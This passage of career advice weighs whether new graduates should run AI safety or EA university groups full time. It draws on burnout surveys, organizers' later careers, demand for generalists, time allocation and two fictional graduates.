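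*Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (Hazell, 2026) reports a more recent survey in which 59% of respondents had experienced burnout, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The roughly 80 respondents chose to take part and worked on several causes, and the published figures do not separate organizers from the rest. A commenter pointed to a study of early-career academics in which 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. AI safety may therefore be no harder on people than other ambitious careers with few permanent jobs.

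Organizers face a particular difficulty because their work and friendships overlap. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes someone who came to Berkeley for a fieldbuilding residency, well connected and fairly sure of wanting to work in the field. This person already found it hard to separate work from private life, and living among colleagues who discussed AI at lunch, at home and at parties made this harder. They burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career. An organizer has the same problem and is also partly responsible for everyone else's social life.

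### Where organizers have gone

When CEA launched its Campus Specialist programme, it rejected the worry that organizing was poor career capital, citing five former student organizers who had done well in the EA movement. A commenter objected that this treated correlation as causation in a post meant to recruit people. Students who start groups are often ambitious and committed enough to get good jobs anyway, and the list left out former organizers who had struggled. All five had organized as students, so their success is also weak evidence of what a graduate gains by organizing full-time instead of taking another job. The commenter believed that organizing could be good for a career and objected only to the evidence. CEA conceded that it should have been more careful and said it would edit the passage.

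Better evidence is scarce. CEA's *Community Building Grants* says that many of the programme's alumni work for other EA organizations or have made long careers in community building, but gives no numbers. The ten former organizers interviewed in 2022 had stayed for two and a half years on average, and none was still doing community building. The New York organizer had heard of others founding charities and companies or going into government and think tanks, but admitted being more likely to remember the extraordinary cases. This organizer next joined the CEA team that had funded the New York post, and about 30 other grantees could have competed for a job like that.

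The only general finding for AI safety groups is that most Pathfinder participants have gone into research, although 80,000 Hours thought their experience suited them to fieldbuilding. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* attributes this to most of these organizers studying computer science or a related field, and to technical jobs usually paying better. More of them are now considering fieldbuilding.

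Running a group does not rule out a research career, but most of the people in these examples organized while studying for a degree. Gabriel Wu directed Harvard's AI safety group as an undergraduate before joining OpenAI, and Ryan Kidd helped run an EA group during a physics PhD before co-leading MATS. Both kept adding to their technical credentials while they organized. A graduate who organizes full time has to build those credentials outside working hours or go without them.

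Nobody appears to have published a study of what happened to a whole cohort of graduates who organized full time. A commenter on Hazell's post noted that someone has already compiled the careers of 647 alumni of nine AI safety and governance fellowships, so a similar study of organizers would be feasible. Without one, it isn't possible to say what proportion found good jobs afterwards or how long it took them.

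### Whether employers want former organizers

The demand for generalists is the best reason to expect that organizers will find work. 80,000 Hours cited estimates by Kairos and Constellation that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, but only about 300 will complete AI safety fellowships outside research. It also reported that IAPS, a policy organization, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it.

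In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists*, a post setting out Kairos and Constellation's case, Topaz (2026) attributes the shortage of generalists to a lack of clear career steps and recognized credentials. The usual way in has been to run a strong university group and then hope that a fieldbuilding organization offers a job. Kairos and Constellation estimated that Pathfinder and Astra, the main programmes for fieldbuilders, lead to only five to ten such hires a year. By comparison, Pathfinder now supports more than 100 organizers each semester, though most have wanted to do research.

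People disagree about whether the shortage extends to those two years out of university. The interviews in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline* suggested that there may be plenty of motivated junior generalists, and that the field mainly lacks senior people with years of experience in operations, management or policy. A leader at one small research organization did not consider the shortage one of its main problems, and had resolved its latest difficulty in operations by hiring someone through a referral. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also found heads of operations and chiefs of staff especially scarce, because most candidates are either committed but junior, or experienced but not committed to the mission.

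Former organizers are on the committed but junior side of that divide. The core requirements Kairos and Constellation list for generalist jobs are commitment to the mission, knowledge of AI safety and general competence. A good organizer can show all three, so they should be a strong candidate for a junior post at an organization like Kairos, but two years of campus organizing will not qualify anyone to be a head of operations.

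Competition for the junior posts is also growing. Kairos reports that since April, MATS has decided to launch a track for founders and fieldbuilders, other new programmes have started, and many more people have begun moving from research into generalist work. Kairos and Constellation's Generator Residency gives 15 to 30 people three months to run a project with mentors and a budget. Graduates who want to become generalists no longer have to run a group first, and those who do run one will be competing with people who had more supervision.

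A commenter on Bergal's post thought that many people avoid fieldbuilding because it feels like "not a real career" and they worry about what would happen if they failed or wanted to leave. The commenter considered this fear mistaken for people above a certain level of ability, especially those who already had jobs in the field, and suggested that Coefficient Giving insure them against failure. It would pay $2,000 to $5,000 a month for five years to anyone it had encouraged to try fieldbuilding who then failed and could not find another decent job. That would total $120,000 to $300,000 per person, but the commenter expected most people to need only a few months of payments.

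The scheme would be cheap only if failed fieldbuilders find other jobs quickly, so a funder who believes they do should be willing to offer it. No funder appears to have done so. The scheme would also work best for people with a previous career to return to. New graduates don't have one and would probably cost more to insure.

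## Deciding whether, when and for how long to organize

For a graduate with no earlier career to return to, it matters which job comes first.

### Which job to take first

An anonymous computer science student asked the EA Forum for advice in a post titled *Should I go straight into EA community building*. The student had started a university EA group that term and was surprised by how easily it had won dozens of people over to the core ideas. CEA was about to advertise campus jobs, but the student had an offer from a fairly prestigious software company and planned to work there for two years before moving into organizing or perhaps AI safety engineering.

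The software job would give the student experience that employers outside EA recognize and skills that are also needed in AI safety engineering. It was hard to postpone, because companies generally reserve graduate openings for people who finished their degree within the past year. The main reason to organize straight away was to do more of it before AI transforms the world.

One commenter thought two years of organizing would prepare the student much better for a career in community building than two years at a startup, because employers and funders in that area value the experience and recent graduates befriend students more easily than older people do. Another asked whether the student wanted to be doing this work in five to ten years, and whether the current opportunity was really good, with a good organization and strategy and some mentoring. If the answer to either was no, software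 might be better. The student was no more than 50% confident of wanting a career in community building, and had realized only days earlier that AI safety engineering might be within reach, so by that test the software job might have been the better choice. Two other commenters suggested organizing for 12 months and then reconsidering.

Those two questions are still a good way to start. The commenter who asked them also said that the student would lose little by organizing first, because software employers care less about credentials and the student could return later. That is less reassuring now. *Policy career planning* (2026) argues that AI is changing which skills are scarce so quickly that nobody can count on their field looking the same in a few years. Organizing jobs can disappear too, as CEA's campus programme did within about a year.

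Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, made a general case for waiting in *The career and the community* (2019). Ngo thought most people in EA should spend at least their first few years building career capital, often outside EA organizations. Ngo argued that new graduates need supervision and may take six months to two years to become a net benefit to an employer, and that the most important skills can be learned in many jobs, since leading one team is good practice for leading another. After a few years elsewhere, Ngo thought, the same person might be more than ten times as valuable to an EA organization, though Ngo was very uncertain about that figure. Ngo made an exception for people who are clearly an excellent fit and learn very fast.

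Ngo also warned that much of the career advice in EA comes from people who work at EA organizations, believe in them and don't want to criticize their friends. A graduate whom other organizers are urging to take over a group should also ask someone with no stake in the answer.

Short AI timelines weaken Ngo's argument, because a graduate who puts off useful work may start it too late. *Policy career planning* expects AI to be able to automate AI research in about four years, with a 10% chance within one year. On those assumptions, it calls a six-year PhD before doing anything useful "insane". It recommends running many small experiments and reviewing one's plans every few months. But it also describes people who became leading experts on a narrow policy question in 12 months, so a year of concentrated learning can still be worthwhile.

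*The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* advises people doing full-time research not to give it up to do more organizing, because the most impactful careers to come out of these groups have often been the organizers' own. Organizers who aren't doing research should ask whether they could become good at it within two or three years. If so, they can use the group to prepare, for instance by running study groups on subjects they need to learn. A graduate with a good offer in AI safety research should therefore normally take it. Whether to take an offer from an ordinary company is less clear, and depends on how much the graduate would learn there and how good the organizing job is.

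### An AI safety group or an EA group

Someone who had run Stanford's EA group and then helped set up MIT AI Alignment, a student group on AI safety, argued that AI safety groups are better for the organizer than EA groups. Running an AI safety group well requires a strong understanding of the technical and policy questions, which makes it easier to move into object-level work later. At MIT, the AI safety programmes also attracted about five times as many applications as the EA ones for a similar amount of outreach. Graduate students and professors were more interested too, and an organizer without a manager could learn a lot from them.

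*Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* attributes part of the two groups' success to outreach focused on the technically interesting parts of alignment rather than its altruistic importance. An organizer has to know the subject to do this convincingly. In one semester the groups had 130 people in 13 weekly reading groups, and 85 attended their two retreats. The groups have also lasted. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024) records a grant of $1.17 million towards their operating costs, and MIT AI Alignment still runs workshops with the Harvard group every semester. However, both universities are unusually good places to find technical talent, and the organizer who made the comparison acknowledged that it rested on a small sample and a short period.

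EA groups have a longer record than AI safety groups. *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be* credits them with attracting people who think very carefully, some of whom could go on to run AI safety groups. The organizer from MIT conceded that AI safety groups had put less emphasis on careful reasoning. In *Why EA community building*, a member of CEA's groups team defends EA groups but also hopes that AI safety groups will keep growing.

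Another critic thought a campus community was a poor fit for AI safety because fewer than 1% of members could get jobs in the field. That estimate now looks too pessimistic for a strong technical university. Georgia Tech's group made about one placement for every ten people it admitted to its courses, although the year was exceptional and some placements were temporary fellowships.

A graduate who wants to work in AI safety afterwards should usually choose an AI safety group. But an EA job with an experienced manager may be better than an AI safety job without one, particularly for someone who has never had a full-time job.

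### How to divide the week

In 2022 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the EA movement, argued against treating community building and object-level work as separate camps. People usually gain from specializing, but organizers are building communities for complicated work, and they can do harm if they know too little about it. Cotton-Barratt wanted organizers to spend at least 20% of their time learning what object-level work needs, by reading about it, talking to the people who do it or doing some themselves. The figure was a guess, and Cotton-Barratt would have found 12% or 30% plausible, but not 2% or 80%. Someone running an introductory course at another person's request could spend less than 20%, though preferably at least 10%.

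Zabel replied that 5 to 10% was enough for a grantmaker. Most of Zabel's decisions were too broad for the details of new research to affect them. AI safety researchers had been asking for much the same kind of recruit for years: very smart, hardworking people who understood their goals and were extremely gifted in a field like mathematics. Zabel had also spent several years on biosecurity strategy and formed detailed views, but found them little more useful for community building than interviewing trusted experts every six months.

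In a reply, 80,000 Hours raised a concern about lost focus. Even in a well-run team, staff may have only 30 to 60% of their time free for their top priority, so spending 20% of their total time on something else would take up between a third and two thirds of that time. 80,000 Hours preferred to give staff 10% of their time for their own projects, and to have people work in an object-level area for a few years before they turn to community building.

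These arguments are good ones for experienced staff but don't apply well to a new graduate. Zabel had already spent a lot of time learning about the main problems and deciding whom to trust, and thought most people who skipped this were making an important mistake. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that Zabel had unusually good access to people doing object-level work. A graduate on a campus far from any AI safety organization has neither advantage, so 20% is a sensible minimum.

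Cotton-Barratt thought that time could be ten weeks a year instead of one day a week. A campus organizer could take those weeks in the summer, when most students are away. Some of the time should be spent finding out why the work matters. When someone who worked on the EA Forum described spending a week on an open problem in alignment, Cotton-Barratt suggested it might have been more useful to spend half the week on the problem and half asking people whether solving it would help.

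Recruitment and logistics can take up most of an organizer's time. An assistant manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund, writing in a personal capacity in 2022, claimed that over 60% of university organizers spent more than 70 to 80% of their EA time on "marketing", and thought the vast majority should spend less than half. The estimate came from informal conversations in which organizers took about five minutes to work out their own figures. The manager defined marketing very broadly, to include running introductory courses, one-to-one outreach and much of the work of organizing events, as well as posters and stalls.

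The critic mainly worried that the most promising students become organizers and then stop learning. New members copy them, and the group begins to look like a Ponzi scheme in which people join to recruit others. The critic suggested that organizers do whatever they need for their own development, such as reading a research report or planning their careers, and invite others to join.

Several commenters agreed but thought this would suit established groups better than new ones. A newcomer who attends a discussion of a technical report may not understand it and never come back. One commenter had avoided organizing because "it's better to skill up" and regretted it because they had badly underestimated how many students would be interested. Another thought that somebody working 15 hours a week on outreach probably achieves more than three times as much as somebody working five. This commenter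 suggested that two or three students, or perhaps one full-time recent graduate, focus on outreach so that everyone else can prepare for object-level careers.

That would be good for the students but could be bad for the graduate, who would spend the year on the work that teaches least about AI safety. One solution is to share the routine tasks. At Georgia Tech, Khire and colleagues want newer organizers to handle finances and application logistics so that those who know the subject best don't have to. CEA's manager for city and national grants suggested that organizers keep about 10% of their time for rest, 10% for their own development and 5% for improving how they work, which leaves 75% for the group, though beginners would need more than 10% for development.

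People with object-level jobs can help with community building without resigning. Greenblatt thinks the two kinds of work complement each other, and in *Ryan Greenblatt's quick takes* he argues that the field runs too few retreats, partly because community building has less status than it should. Shlegeris encourages Redwood's staff to take part in community building. A researcher who gives a talk, or spends an hour with a promising student an organizer has found, can offer knowledge that a full-time organizer may not have.

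### Trying it first

A graduate can learn a lot about their fit for organizing before giving up another job. Georgia Tech's group gives prospective organizers a two-week trial, which shows how quickly they respond, whether they finish tasks, how well they work with others and whether they care enough to put in the hours. The trial also lets them see whether they like the work.

Helping to run one retreat is another good test. Bergal thinks events can change people's careers even if they aren't exceptionally good, so a beginner can do something useful. Running them mostly takes initiative, social skill and the ability to get things done. Rachel Weinberg, whom Bergal interviewed, ran retreats as an intern while at university. She also took a semester off to study AI safety, decided she wasn't interested in research, and later founded The Curve, a conference about AI.

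People can volunteer from almost anywhere. *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* describes someone who had two career advice calls, then redesigned one AI safety organization's events page and another's whole website. Work like this tests operations and communication skills more than recruiting skills, and gives the volunteer something to show employers.

The Generator Residency is a more serious test, with a stipend of $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, projects in the first cohort included supporting university groups, running workshops and serving as chief of staff at new organizations. Part-time organizing may help applicants get in, since a comment on *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* says outreach for the residency focused heavily on group organizers. Kairos and Constellation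 hoped that most residents looking for work would have full-time jobs within 12 months of finishing, so nobody can judge the first cohort by that standard until late August 2027.

Some people only find out whether organizing suits them by doing it. One technical researcher almost turned down a post as co-director of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub in 2024, and planned to return to research after a year. The researcher found that they preferred running projects and managing people, and a year later was managing hiring, programmes and events at a larger AI safety organization. This is only one success story, and the researcher already had the technical background that many organizers lack. But planning to leave after a year made taking the job much less risky.

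### What to settle before accepting, and when to leave

The most important question is who will manage the organizer. If nobody will, the graduate should find an experienced person who agrees to meet regularly and criticize the work, since mentoring from other student organizers covers only part of the job. The grant should last at least a year and include a few months' pay for a job search. The funder should also agree in writing to time for learning, because the organizer will drop that first in a busy term.

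An organizer should also write down what they expect to achieve. CEA's grants manager read many groups' plans and found that they very rarely made explicit predictions about impact. Without a prediction, it is hard to know whether a result is disappointing. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes a group at the University of British Columbia whose founder knew of about seven former participants working in AI safety, but had expected more members to be pursuing such careers given how much interest there had been.

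Numbers also make it easier to drop programmes that aren't working. Georgia Tech's group ran intensive technical study groups with about 40 participants, found that only two still worked with the group, and replaced the study groups with workshops lasting two or three hours. It is a bad sign if an organizer keeps a programme going mainly because other groups have one. *University EA groups need fixing* describes a group president who felt pressure to hold a retreat because good organizers were supposed to. The retreat went well socially, but the president felt like a failure for not convincing anyone to take EA seriously, even though that wasn't meant to be the goal. The president stepped down after a year and left the movement.

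Other warning signs are that the organizer no longer has time to learn, keeps postponing holidays, or thanks newcomers for their objections but can't answer them. It is also a bad sign if the most committed members mostly want to recruit more members. An organizer can fix some of this by cancelling events, but if the problems continue for a second term, the job probably needs to change.

Six months is long enough to see whether the organizer is learning and likes the work. The first results can show within a year, since some recruits start useful work within months. The organizer should decide about a second year a few months before the money runs out, while there is still time to apply for jobs and train a successor.

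*The short timelines strategy* recommends choosing successors well in advance and gradually giving them more responsibility, because they can't learn everything from a handover document. It's a warning sign if only one person knows the passwords and contacts, or if students can't find out how to apply to lead the group. Handing over a group is much easier than reviving one that has closed, and an organizer with a successor in place can leave without undoing the year's work.

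### Two invented graduates

Ruth and Callum are fictional. Ruth is finishing a master's degree in machine learning and has an offer of a one-year research job at an AI safety nonprofit. Her university's AI safety group has also found money for her to run it full time for a year.

Ruth should take the research job. The offer may not come again, and the job would teach her things she would also need as an organizer. She can still give the group about two hours a week, or 5% of her working time, by leading a reading group on papers she has to read for work and meeting students the organizers recommend. She can also help at one retreat. After a year she should compare how much she has enjoyed each kind of work, and she can switch to organizing if she prefers it. That switch is easier than moving from organizing into research. The answer might be different if the research job had no good supervisor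 or if she already knew she disliked research.

Callum has a history degree, ran a large student conference very well, and has no research offer. His two offers are a graduate operations job at a logistics company and a one-year grant to run an AI safety group alone. He thinks he would like to be doing fieldbuilding in ten years, but has never tried it. Before graduating, he should help with a retreat and apply for the Generator Residency and for junior jobs at organizations that support many groups. If he gets one of these jobs with a good manager, he should prefer it to both current offers.

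If he doesn't, the logistics company is a strong alternative, since it would give him a manager and train him in work for which AI safety organizations struggle to hire senior people. He should accept the organizing grant only if he can find an experienced mentor, spend ten weeks of the year learning about AI safety, and keep three months' pay for a job search. If the funder won't agree, he should join the company for a year and help the group in the evenings.

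Suppose the funder agrees and Callum starts in September. He might predict that by the following summer three members will have won places on selective programmes and two students will be ready to take over. In March he should check whether that still looks likely, whether he understands AI safety much better than he did in September, and whether he wants to do the same job again. If any answer is no, he should spend the spring applying for jobs and handing over the group, even if the funder offers him a second year.
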